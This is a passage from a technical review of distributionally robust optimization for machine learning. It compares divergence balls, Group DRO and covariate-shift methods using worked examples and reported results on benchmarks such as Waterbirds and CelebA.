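| 20% | 1.15 (74%) | 0.83 (63%) | 0.58 (53%) |
| 30% | 0.79 (62%) | 0.53 (51%) | 0.34 (42%) |
| 50% | 0.37 (43%) | 0.19 (33%) | 0.08 (24%) |

For example, a classifier might err on 8% of one group and 12% of another. The two groups start out equal in size, but their shares may shift to anywhere from 20% to 80%. The worst admissible mix has 80% of people in the second group, which gives an error of 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 8% = 11.2%. The KL ball that covers this range has radius 0.19 and a worst-case error of about 33%.

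The distribution that produces the 33% error mainly changes the groups internally, so that the error rises from 8% to 28% in the first and from 12% to 37% in the second. Unlike a demographic shift, it barely changes the group shares, raising the second group's from 50% to only 52.5%. That change uses about 0.0013 of the divergence budget of 0.193, or less than 1%.

The worst-case figure also doesn't depend on how the mistakes divide between the groups, which is the one fact that matters for this shift. A classifier with 10% error in both groups keeps that error under every mix. A classifier with no errors in the first group and 20% error in the second reaches 16%. The ball gives 33% for both classifiers.

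At such radii, the ball allows enough corruption of the features and labels within each group to triple the error rate. Taturyan and colleagues call this corruption arbitrary, which is a little too strong because the budget still limits it. Their own guarantees cover only changes in group shares, and the error terms in those guarantees vanish as the sample grows, unlike the excess of a ball with a fixed radius.

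### Why the worst case ranks classifiers by ordinary error

The examples above used only the overall error rate to compute the worst case. Hu and colleagues proved that the overall error rate is always enough for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. By their Theorem 1, a model whose worst-case error is below 100% has a lower worst-case error than another model exactly when its ordinary error is lower. If a model's worst-case error is 100%, every model with at least as much ordinary error also has a worst-case error of 100%. The theorem holds for any f-divergence ball, any class of models, and both the true distribution and the training sample.

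The proof starts with any weights the adversary might use. It replaces each weight on a mistake with the average weight over the mistakes, and each weight on a correct answer with the average over the correct answers. The error under Q stays the same, and because f is convex, the divergence does not rise. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, and the worst-case error q depends on the model only through its ordinary error p.

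A second model with a higher ordinary error p′ has a worst-case error above q. If p′ is already at least q, this holds because the adversary can always raise the error somewhat. If p′ lies between p and q, the adversary starts closer to q, so it can reach q without using its whole budget and use the rest to push the error higher.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) give a shorter argument for the CVaR case in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. The worst fraction α of the data includes as many of the classifier's mistakes as will fit. A classifier with average error p therefore has worst-case error min{1, p/α}, which never falls when p rises.

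Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error over the ball therefore means choosing the one with the lowest ordinary error, which can be the wrong choice for the shift at hand. Suppose a second classifier errs on 10.5% of each group. Its worst-case error over the ball is 33.6%, against 32.8% for the classifier with errors of 8% and 12%, so it ranks lower. But when the second group grows to 80%, the second classifier does better, with 10.5% error against 11.2%.

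### How far the ball inflates small errors

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study the function that turns ordinary error into worst-case error. The Cressie–Read family has one member for each k > 1,

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

The case k = 2 is half the chi-square divergence used here, and the limit k → 1 is KL. For ordinary error p, the worst-case error q solves

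q^k / p^(k−1) + (1 − q)^k / (1 − p)^(k−1) = 1 + k(k − 1)ρ,

until p reaches (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(−1/(k−1)), from where q is 100%. For k = 2 this is the formula for error rates given earlier.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that, below this point, the slope of the function is of order 1 + (ρ/p)^(1/k). The function is steepest for small p, so the ball inflates rare mistakes the most. As p goes to zero, q shrinks only like p^(1 − 1/k). For KL, q shrinks even more slowly, like ρ/log(1/p).

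In the demographic example, a group grows from 50% to 80%, so no data point becomes more than 1.6 times as common. A good classifier's error therefore cannot exceed 1.6 times its old value, and it reaches that limit only if every mistake lies in the growing group. The balls in the table have the smallest radii that cover this shift, 0.36 for chi-square and 0.19 for KL.

| Ordinary error | Largest error under the group shift | Worst case, chi-square ball | Worst case, KL ball |
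|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 28% | 33% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.61% | 3.9% |

The ball overstates the error after a shift by a larger factor when the classifier is more accurate. An ordinary error of 0.625% is enough to guarantee at most 1% error after the group shift. The same guarantee requires an ordinary error of 0.026% with the chi-square ball, and about 16 mistakes per trillion with the KL ball.

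Guarding against every distribution in the ball takes more data but not a different training method. Any model that minimises the error on the training sample also minimises the worst-case error there, and Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that training this way needs close to the smallest possible amount of data. If some model in the class makes no mistakes, ordinary learning to error ε takes a sample proportional to 1/ε. Reaching a worst-case error of ε over a chi-square ball of fixed radius takes a sample proportional to 1/ε² once ε is small, so halving ε requires four times as much data instead of twice as much.

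### What training on a smooth loss changes

In practice, practitioners train classifiers on a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, because the 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Robust training on a surrogate could in principle produce a different classifier from ERM, and Hu and colleagues' other two theorems concern this case.

Theorem 2 assumes that the model can be any measurable function, that the true P is known, and that f is differentiable. The surrogate must treat the classes symmetrically and be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising its average over all functions yields the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for every input. The common surrogates meet both conditions. Under these assumptions, robust training also yields the Bayes classifier for the training distribution, at least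 wherever the worst-case distribution puts any probability. For KL and a bounded loss, that is everywhere P puts any probability.

To see why, take an input that has label A 70% of the time and label B 30% of the time. The robust classifier is optimal for the reweighted data, so if it predicted B, the adversary must have given B more than 7/3 times the weight of A. But a classifier that predicts B has a lower loss on B than on A, so the adversary could raise the average loss by moving weight from B back to A. This would also make the weights more equal, so it would not increase the divergence. The original weights therefore could not have been the worst case. The adversary can make the classifier less confident that the label is A, but it cannot change the decision.

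Theorem 3 drops the assumption of unlimited models and data. It covers any model with a single real-valued output and a differentiable loss, including linear models and neural networks. Under these conditions, every stationary point of robust training (where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is that of the original loss multiplied by a factor that never falls as the original loss rises.

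At a stationary point, the gradient of the worst-case risk is the ordinary gradient with each point's contribution multiplied by its worst-case weight. These weights depend only on the loss and rise with it. Averaging a new loss, whose slope with respect to the original loss equals the weight, therefore gives the same stationary point.

For KL, the weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), and the steeper loss is λ exp(ℓ/λ) up to a constant factor. Let a be the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−a)), so at λ = 1 the steeper loss is 1 + e^(−a), which is the exponential loss plus a constant. Robust logistic regression at λ = 1 is therefore ordinary training with the exponential loss. That loss is also a calibrated surrogate, so the target is still the same Bayes classifier.

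Hu and colleagues show that a steeper version of a convex, calibrated margin loss remains calibrated if points on the decision boundary get positive weight. This condition always holds for KL. For chi-square it can fail at large radii, when the threshold η rises above the loss at the boundary and only clearly misclassified points get positive weight.

Together, the theorems explain how the worst-case error can be very pessimistic while the classifier trained against it may be hardly more robust than the ERM one. The adversary can make any classifier's mistakes more common, so the only defence is to make fewer mistakes, which ERM already tries to do. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, ball training gave a higher ordinary error than ERM on every dataset, so by Theorem 1 its worst-case error was also higher.

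Reweighting also changes little when a network is flexible enough to fit every training point almost perfectly, because all the losses are then near zero. *Contextures* (2025) concludes that reweighting and DRO may produce models too similar to ERM to improve on it, unless training also uses strong regularisation, early stopping or a different kind of loss.

### Outliers and wrong labels

The steeper loss does reliably give outliers more influence. Suppose a point is mislabelled and the classifier confidently predicts the opposite label, giving a margin of −5. This point pulls on the model about twice as hard as a point on the decision boundary if the loss is logistic, and 148 times as hard if it is exponential.

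The same effect appears in CVaR's weights. If 2% of the labels are wrong and those points have the highest losses, they supply a fifth of the training signal when CVaR trains on the worst tenth of the data.

The ball also guards against a rise in label noise within groups, which a structured shift never causes. Label noise is part of the distribution of Y given X, and changing the group proportions leaves that distribution the same within each group. If the classifier's 10% error comes entirely from wrong labels, the KL ball's 33% is its error on a population in which a third of the labels are wrong. No choice of classifier can protect against that, and there may be no reason to expect it under the test conditions.

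In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples with ERM, CVaR and a chi-square ball, and measured accuracy overall and on the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. Both robust methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily throughout, so the optimiser was working properly.

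The researchers then trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the robust methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM performed only slightly worse, while the robust methods deteriorated badly again.

The second step, flipping labels, is more convincing because it adds errors whose cause is known. Deleting high-loss points removes genuine hard cases along with outliers, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, which makes the problem easier for any method that concentrates on hard cases.

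DORO reduces the influence of outliers by discarding the fraction ε of each training batch with the highest losses and applying the ball to the rest. It improved accuracy and stability on the original data. The user must set ε at least as high as the true share of outliers, which is usually unknown. Discarding high-loss points can also conflict with the purpose of the ball, because members of a neglected minority have high losses too, and the user cannot distinguish them from mislabelled points by loss alone.

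Chan and colleagues describe the same conflict from the perspective of robust statistics, whose methods are designed to find suspicious points and reduce their influence, whereas DRO increases it. Without assumptions about the true distribution, any extreme point may be genuine, so there are no grounds for discounting it.

### Where the ball can still help

These theorems concern the 0–1 loss, but only Theorem 2 needs a very rich model class. Theorem 1 holds for any class, and Theorem 3 for nearly any model trained by gradients. Theorem 3 shows only that robust training amounts to ERM with a different loss. When the model cannot fit everything, a different loss can give a usefully different classifier, and the gains Duchi and Namkoong reported on typewritten digits may be an example. Such a gain comes from the choice of surrogate loss, since the worst-case error rate is never lower for a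 classifier that makes more mistakes overall.

The reply is stronger for regression, where the training loss is usually also the loss that matters when the model is used. Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss can make a regression model more robust in that case, but they warn about outliers.

In a numerical version of Duchi and Namkoong's example with hidden groups, a model must predict a single number for everyone, when 90% of people have the value 0 and 10% have the value 1. Under squared loss, ERM predicts 0.1, and the minority's loss is 0.81. CVaR with α = 0.2 weights the two groups equally and predicts 0.5, which reduces the minority's loss to 0.25 but raises the average loss from 0.09 to 0.25.

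The method works here because the group determines the loss completely, so the adversary can only raise the loss by changing the group shares. If we add normal noise with standard deviation 1 to every value, group membership explains only about 2% of the variance of the loss at the ERM prediction. In a chi-square ball of moderate size, the adversary therefore uses about 98% of its divergence budget to make large noise values more common.

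When losses are heavy-tailed, a KL ball of any fixed radius may contain distributions with an infinite mean even if the mean under P is finite, according to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025). If the tail of P follows a power law, the ball also contains distributions with a strictly heavier tail. A regression model with heavy-tailed errors can therefore have an infinite worst-case risk whatever it predicts, so minimising that risk gives no basis for choosing between predictions.

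Theorem 1 covers only deterministic classifiers, so Zhai and colleagues avoid it in classification by randomising, which needs no assumption about the shift. Suppose five classifiers each have 90% accuracy, at least four of them are right on every data point, and one is picked at random for each prediction. Average accuracy is still 90%, because randomising only spreads the mistakes more evenly, but no point has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer. The error on the worst tenth of the data falls from 100% to 20%, and the worst-case error over the KL ball of radius 0.19 falls from 33% to 16%. The method requires classifiers that make different mistakes, which is hard to arrange when the mistakes come from noise in the labels.

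The best argument for the ball is the one Duchi and Namkoong began with, that the groups are unknown. A chi-square ball of radius 1/α − 1 contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least a share α of the population, so its worst-case risk bounds each group's risk. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues use the square of that radius, which is 81 for α = 0.1, although 9 would be enough. Even with a radius of 9, the bound for a classifier with 10% error is 100%, as calculated earlier, because a hidden group could consist entirely of its mistakes. Information about the groups rules out that possibility, and Hu and colleagues use it by requiring all the points in a group to have the same density ratio.

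## How much is gained if only group proportions can change?

If every point in a group must have the same density ratio, the adversary chooses one weight per group instead of one per data point. Hu and colleagues build their method on this restriction, known as latent prior probability change. They assume that each data point is generated by randomly drawing a group, then drawing an input and label from that group. The group proportions may change between training and use, but the distribution within each group stays the same.

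The user supplies the categories, which can be class labels or finer types within a class, such as the three types of flu within a flu diagnosis. They can also be times and places of collection, since data collected at the same time and place are likely to become more or less common together.

### The worst case over group weights

Let p_g be the share of group g in training, R_g the model's average loss in that group, and R its overall average loss. The adversary chooses weights w_g to solve

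maximise Σ p_g w_g R_g, subject to w_g ≥ 0, Σ p_g w_g = 1 and Σ p_g f(w_g) ≤ ρ.

This has the same form as the problem for the joint ball, with groups in place of data points and group averages in place of individual losses, so the earlier solutions carry over. For KL, the worst-case weights are

w_g = exp(R_g/λ) / Σ_h p_h exp(R_h/λ),

where a binary search finds the λ that makes the divergence equal ρ. For chi-square, as long as no weight is negative,

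worst-case risk = R + √ρ · √(Σ p_g (R_g − R)²).

The last factor is the spread of the group risks. In the joint ball's formula, this factor is instead the standard deviation of the loss over all data points. Allowing only group proportions to change therefore removes the variation within groups, which in classification is usually most of the total.

The earlier classifier errs on 8% of one group and 12% of another, with equal shares in training, so the standard deviation of the group errors is 2 percentage points. If the second group grows to 80%, the chi-square divergence is 0.36, and the worst-case error over a group ball of that radius is 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 11.2%. This is exactly the error under the worst admissible mix, whereas the joint ball of the same radius gives 28%. The ranking of classifiers also changes. The classifier that errs on 10.5% of each group has a worst-case error of 10.5%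 over the group ball, so it now ranks first, which is correct for this shift.

These formulas don't include the number of inputs, but the result depends heavily on how the data are grouped. With a single group, the method reduces to ERM, and with a separate group for every training point, it is equivalent to using the joint ball.

Limiting the number of groups also makes the worst case easier to learn. Hu and colleagues prove that, for linear models under mild conditions, the trained model's worst-case risk approaches the best achievable value at a rate of n^(−1/4) or faster, even when the divergence is KL. Duchi and Namkoong prove lower bounds that rule out any such rate in general for the joint KL ball.

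### The gain on eight datasets

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, the joint ball and the group ball on eight classification datasets. They trained linear models with cross-entropy loss, set the KL radius to 0.5 for both balls, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data. In the first set of tests, the groups were the class labels. In a second set, on four of the datasets, the researchers merged several original classes into one and used the resulting sub-categories as groups. The table shows some of the results. The worst-case error is the largest test error over the group ball.

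| Dataset (groups) | Ordinary error: ERM / joint ball / group ball | Worst-case error: ERM / joint ball / group ball |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (classes) | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7% | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1% |
| Phishing (classes) | 6.1 / 6.4 / 6.0% | 7.6 / 8.2 / 6.5% |
| Satimage (classes) | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2% | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6% |
| Letter (sub-categories) | 17.5 / 28.0 / 34.2% | 52.1 / 60.1 / 43.0% |
| MNIST (sub-categories) | 13.3 / 13.7 / 17.3% | 22.6 / 23.2 / 19.9% |

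On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the group method nearly equalised the error across the two classes, and its worst-case error is only 0.4 points above its ordinary error. The joint ball brought no improvement. It would also be a far more pessimistic evaluation measure, because the ERM classifier's worst-case error is about 59% over a joint KL ball of radius 0.5, against 30.4% over the group ball.

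How much the group method raises ordinary error varies widely between datasets. It doubles the error on Letter and does not raise it on Phishing. Suppose a user expects either no shift or the shift that is worst for whichever model is in use. The group method then has the lower expected error if the probability of the worst shift is at least 23% on Adult and at least 65% on Letter.

The worst-case figures use the same groups and radius as training, so they favour the group method. They show that the protection carries over to test data, but not that real shifts follow the chosen groups. On Satimage with class groups, the method failed even on this favourable measure and raised the ordinary error by seven points. Hu and colleagues report that each method did best on its own objective when they measured the training loss instead of the error rate, so the likely cause is the mismatch between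 cross-entropy and the error rate.

### Taking the worst group outright

Group DRO drops the radius and allows any mix of the groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large neural networks. Since the risk of a mix is a weighted average of the group risks, no mix is worse than the worst single group, and the objective becomes

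min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ).

A KL ball over the group proportions gives the same objective once its radius reaches log(1/p_g) for the smallest group, because it then contains every distribution that puts all its weight on one group. On Waterbirds, one of Sagawa and colleagues' datasets, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so this radius is 4.45 nats. A joint ball of that radius would give a worst-case error of 100% for any classifier that errs on more than 1.2% of the data. With the group ball, the worst-case error is the classifier's highest error rate on any actual group.

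Sagawa and colleagues define groups by combining the label with an attribute that predicts the label in training but may not predict it in use. In Waterbirds, the label is waterbird or landbird, the attribute is the background, and 95% of waterbirds appear on water. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender, with 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the label is whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is the presence of words such as "never", which are common in contradictions.

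Their training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add to 1.
3. Update the model by a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

Groups with persistently high loss thus gain influence gradually. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their algorithm shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. Training with their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

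A simpler alternative is to give all groups equal weight throughout. For convex losses some fixed set of weights gives the same model as Group DRO, although finding it means solving the robust problem first. For non-convex losses there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to 1.0. Their main comparison, with all three methods tuned, gave these test accuracies:

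| Dataset | Average: ERM / equal weights / Group DRO | Worst group: ERM / equal weights / Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 95.1 / 93.5% | 63.7 / 88.0 / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 92.9 / 92.9% | 47.8 / 83.3 / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 81.2 / 81.4% | 66.4 / 64.8 / 77.7% |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image datasets, weighting the groups equally achieves most of that gain, so much of the benefit comes from knowing the groups and relatively little from the worst-case optimisation. The exception is MultiNLI, where equal weights made the model fit the rare group very closely and the other groups less well.

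### Large networks and small groups

The gains depend on preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Trained to convergence with standard settings on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both reached about 100% training accuracy in every group and 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group. When all training losses are near zero, the adversary can barely raise the loss by changing the group proportions. A much stronger penalty on large network weights raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8% because it lost accuracy on the rare group first. Stopping training early had a similar effect. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but the penalty did not.

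Even when only group proportions can change, models generalise worse on small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. If C is too large, the model does well on small groups but worse on large ones.

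Tuning requires a good estimate of the worst group's accuracy. The Waterbirds validation set was unusually helpful for this because the researchers balanced its backgrounds. They warn that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data. For a group with 56 examples, for instance, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

### When the worst group is the noisiest

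Restricting the adversary to groups does not remove the earlier problem with label noise if some groups are noisier than others. Suppose a model must predict one number for two groups. Values in the first group average 0 with noise variance 1, and values in the second average 1 with noise variance 4. Under squared loss, the second group has the higher expected loss for every prediction between 0 and 1, so Group DRO predicts 1 and gives the first group no weight.

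The remedy is to replace a group's loss with its regret, which is the loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that group. In the example, the noise variances cancel and the prediction becomes 0.5. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising the largest regret over the groups also minimises the largest regret over all their mixtures, so the guarantee still holds for regret. The lowest achievable loss is unknown and must be estimated from the data.

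Researchers now use this idea to decide how much data from each source to train large models on. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) sets the mix of text sources for pretraining language models by minimising the worst-case loss in excess of a reference model's. *ProMix* (2026) applies a similar objective to robots that learn from demonstrations. Compared with equal sampling, it raised the success rate from 51.4% to 68.5% in the worst domain and from 68.4% to 76.2% on average. Without the reference model, the method gave too much weight to the domains with the highest loss, which were typically the noisiest.

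Noise in the estimated losses is a separate difficulty. DoReMi's weights can oscillate so much that finding a stable mix may take a large part of the training corpus, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026). In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. Under plain Group DRO, the worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps, usually by a margin smaller than the noise. A brief spike in the code loss raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed there until training ended, even though code was no longer the worst domain.

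The exponential update explains this persistence. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights is η times the sum of all past differences in loss, so a spike in loss stays in the sum permanently. Chen and colleagues instead recompute a baseline mix at each update, clip extreme losses, and measure how far each domain's performance has fallen from its own best level. A KL penalty then limits how far the weights can move from the baseline. The resulting model ranked first on most of their six benchmarks.

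*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust* (2026) uses a similar penalty that pulls the group weights towards equality, to stop training from concentrating on one hard group of medical scans. Both methods restore the limit that Hu and colleagues placed on the adversary, since a KL penalty has the same effect as a KL radius.

### Missing or badly chosen groups

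Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, but these labels are often unavailable (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Several methods infer them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model first and gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. SSA learns to predict the groups from a small labelled set and then runs Group DRO. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies on CelebA of 47.7% for ERM, 81.5% for JTT, 89.8% for SSA and 89.3% for Group DRO with the true labels. On Waterbirds the figures are 62.6%, 83.8%, 89.0% and 90.6%, in the same order.

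Inferred groups can therefore come close to true ones on these benchmarks. But the comparison still uses group labels, because the researchers tuned the methods by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The benchmarks also have one strong misleading attribute, which makes the hidden groups comparatively easy to find.

Allowing only group proportions to change does not reduce the worst-case error below that of the joint ball if one group contains exactly the current classifier's mistakes and another its correct answers. The joint ball's adversary needs only two weights, one for the mistakes and one for the correct answers, and the group ball allows both. JTT avoids this by fixing its groups before the second round of training.

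Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, regroup mathematics problems during training by how often a language model currently solves them, and use Group DRO to shift training towards the harder groups. For three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with a standard method. This is evidence that the group weights make a useful curriculum, but it doesn't measure protection against a change in group proportions, because the groups are defined by the model's performance and not by anything that changes in the world.

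Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong attributes. On CelebA they replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct grouping and 37.8% with ERM. The test is fairly mild because lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, and a grouping unrelated to the real shift would not give this protection.

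### Shifts inside groups

If the data within a group also change, the target distribution lies outside the set whatever the radius. Jo and colleagues created such shifts in the smallest group of each dataset. For blond men in CelebA, they trained only on images without glasses and tested on images with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. For waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, they trained on waterfowl and tested on seabirds, and accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.7% (with mislabelled species corrected in the unshifted data).

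The remedy has two levels. The group shares can change freely, and each group's distribution can also move by a limited Wasserstein distance, which is larger for smaller groups. The method measures this distance between the network's internal representations of images, not between pixels. An f-divergence ball within each group would not help here, because it can only reweight the training images, and none of the blond men in training wears glasses. The method reached 72.1% on the shifted CelebA data and 93.7% on the shifted Waterbirds data. On CelebA, average accuracy was 1.1 points lower than with Group DRO. The drop from 90.4% to 72.1% on CelebA is still large, so the second level recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

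### Mixtures of several data sources

When the groups are hospitals, regions or time periods, Group DRO optimises for the worst case over the convex hull of the source distributions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With five sources, this set has only four free dimensions, however many input variables the data have. Its small size keeps the worst case realistic, but data from a new hospital with a different scanner are unlikely to be an exact mixture of data from the old ones.

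Some guarantees hold even when the target distribution is not an exact mixture of the sources. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) look for a few directions that capture most of the variation in data from several sources. Because this task depends only on covariances, the guarantee holds whenever the target's covariance matrix lies in the convex hull of the sources' covariance matrices.

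The method was tested on measurements of carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy exchange from towers around the world, with five climate regions used for training and the rest for testing. Over 20 choices of training regions, the variation captured in the worst test region was a median of 16.6% higher, in relative terms, than with pooled data, while average performance on the training regions was a median of 7.5% lower. The test regions were not chosen to lie in the hull, so this result is better evidence of how the method performs under real shifts than a test on reweighted groups.

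Unlabelled inputs from the target can make the uncertainty set more relevant. In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fix the input distribution at the target's and mix only the sources' distributions of Y given X. In a simulation with two sources, this gave a lower worst-case risk than Group DRO or ERM, but they measured that risk over the set their own method uses.

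*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) criticises the hull approach because it does not quantify how likely the hull is to contain the target. The paper instead treats the sources and the target as independent draws from one distribution over distributions, which leads to guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Those guarantees depend on the target resembling a random draw from the same pool as the sources.

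*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) builds its uncertainty set from a list of possible input distributions, or environments, and a list of possible ways of labelling, such as different annotators. Each pairing of an input distribution with a way of labelling gives one complete distribution, and the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of these. The worst case is again a single pairing, so training compares a finite number of risks and needs no radius.

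The set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two of its members, bounds how much the loss can rise anywhere in the set. If there is one environment and each annotator always gives the same label to the same input, the diameter is the highest rate at which any two annotators disagree. For ten annotators, about 375 examples labelled by all ten are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

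The diameter can give a much looser bound than the direct comparison. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, and each independently gets 10% wrong. They disagree on 18% of cases, so for a classifier that is always right, the bound on its error against one annotator's labels is 28%, while its actual error against either annotator is 10%. Venkatesh and colleagues tested their bounds only on synthetic data, and they note that someone must first list the candidate environments and annotators, which may be difficult when conditions change quickly.

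## How much is gained if only some variables or mechanisms can change?

A modeller who has no list of groups to reweight can instead name the variables whose distribution may change and assume that the distribution of everything else, given those variables, stays the same. The best-known assumption of this type is covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the distribution of labels for each input does not change.

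### When only the inputs can shift

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, train models against every subpopulation of inputs that makes up at least a share α of the data. They call the method marginal DRO. The density ratio can depend on x but not on y, so all data points with the same input have the same weight, and only their average loss matters. Write R(x) = E_P[ℓ | X = x] for that average. The two worst cases are then

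covariate-only: min over η of { η + (1/α) · E_P[(R(X) − η)₊] },

joint: min over η of { η + (1/α) · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] }.

The first is the average over the worst share α of the expected losses, and the second is the average over the worst share α of the raw losses. To compare them, fix η and an input x. The function (t − η)₊ is convex in t, so by Jensen's inequality

(R(x) − η)₊ ≤ E_P[(ℓ − η)₊ | X = x].

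The inequality still holds after averaging over x, and it holds for every η, so the covariate-only worst case can't exceed the joint one. The two sides differ at x only if the loss there is sometimes above η and sometimes below it. For a fixed model and input, the loss varies only because the label varies, so the whole difference comes from label noise, the variation in Y that X does not explain.

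For chi-square balls, the simple formula changes as it did with groups: the standard deviation of R(X) replaces that of the loss.

How much this restriction helps depends on the source of the errors. Suppose a classifier errs only because 10% of the labels are wrong, at the same rate for every input. Then R(x) is 0.1 everywhere, and the covariate-only worst case is 10% at any radius, against 33% for the joint KL ball of radius 0.19. If X determines Y, however, R(x) is either 0 or 1, so the adversary can still pick out exactly the misclassified inputs and the restriction doesn't help. It also doesn't help in the earlier example with 1,000 shifted normal coordinates, because all of those coordinates are inputs. The ball still needs a radius of 5 nats and still raises the loss ℓ = x₁ by 3.16.

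### A regression with noise on one side

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a line through the origin. X is uniform between 0 and 1 for 85% of the data and between −1 and 0 for the other 15%. The label is |X|, with standard normal noise added only when X is positive. The model predicts θX, and the loss is the absolute error.

The line θ = 1 fits the majority as well as any line can. Its average loss is 0.80 on the right, all of it noise, and 1.00 on the left, where the prediction has the wrong sign. With α = 0.15, the joint worst case for this line is 1.89 and the covariate-only worst case is 1.16. About three quarters of the joint worst case consists of right-hand points with unusually large noise, which no θ could predict. The covariate-only adversary puts 60% of its weight on inputs below −0.4, where the line is systematically wrong.

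Duchi and colleagues report that performance is most uniform near θ = 0, where the expected loss is at most 1.17 at any input. At θ = 1, the expected loss at x = −1 is 2. Of the methods they compared, only the one restricted to covariate shifts found a line that fits both sides.

### Letting only a few inputs shift

When some inputs are very unlikely to shift, Duchi and colleagues let only a subset X₁, such as geographic location, change and treat the remaining inputs as if they were part of the label. The expected loss given X₁ = x₁, R(x₁), averages out the variation in loss that X₁ doesn't explain, so the worst case falls again by the same convexity argument.

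Suppose the loss is the sum of 1,000 independent standard normal inputs divided by √1,000, so that its standard deviation is 1. If the means of ten inputs rise by 0.1, the expected loss rises by 0.032. A KL ball needs a radius of 0.05 to contain this shift, whether it is centred on the joint distribution of all the inputs or on that of the ten alone. The joint ball allows the expected loss to rise by 0.32, because the adversary can shift all 1,000 inputs. The ball around the ten inputs allows a rise of 0.032, equal to the actual rise.

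The assumption that Y given X stays fixed is natural when people produce the labels by looking at X, as in image annotation. It is doubtful when an unrecorded variable affects the label. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. Income and location also matter, they vary between racial groups, and the data omit them. If C stands for the unrecorded variables, they assume that knowing C would change the expected loss at any input by at most δ:

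|E_P[ℓ | X, C] − E_P[ℓ | X]| ≤ δ.

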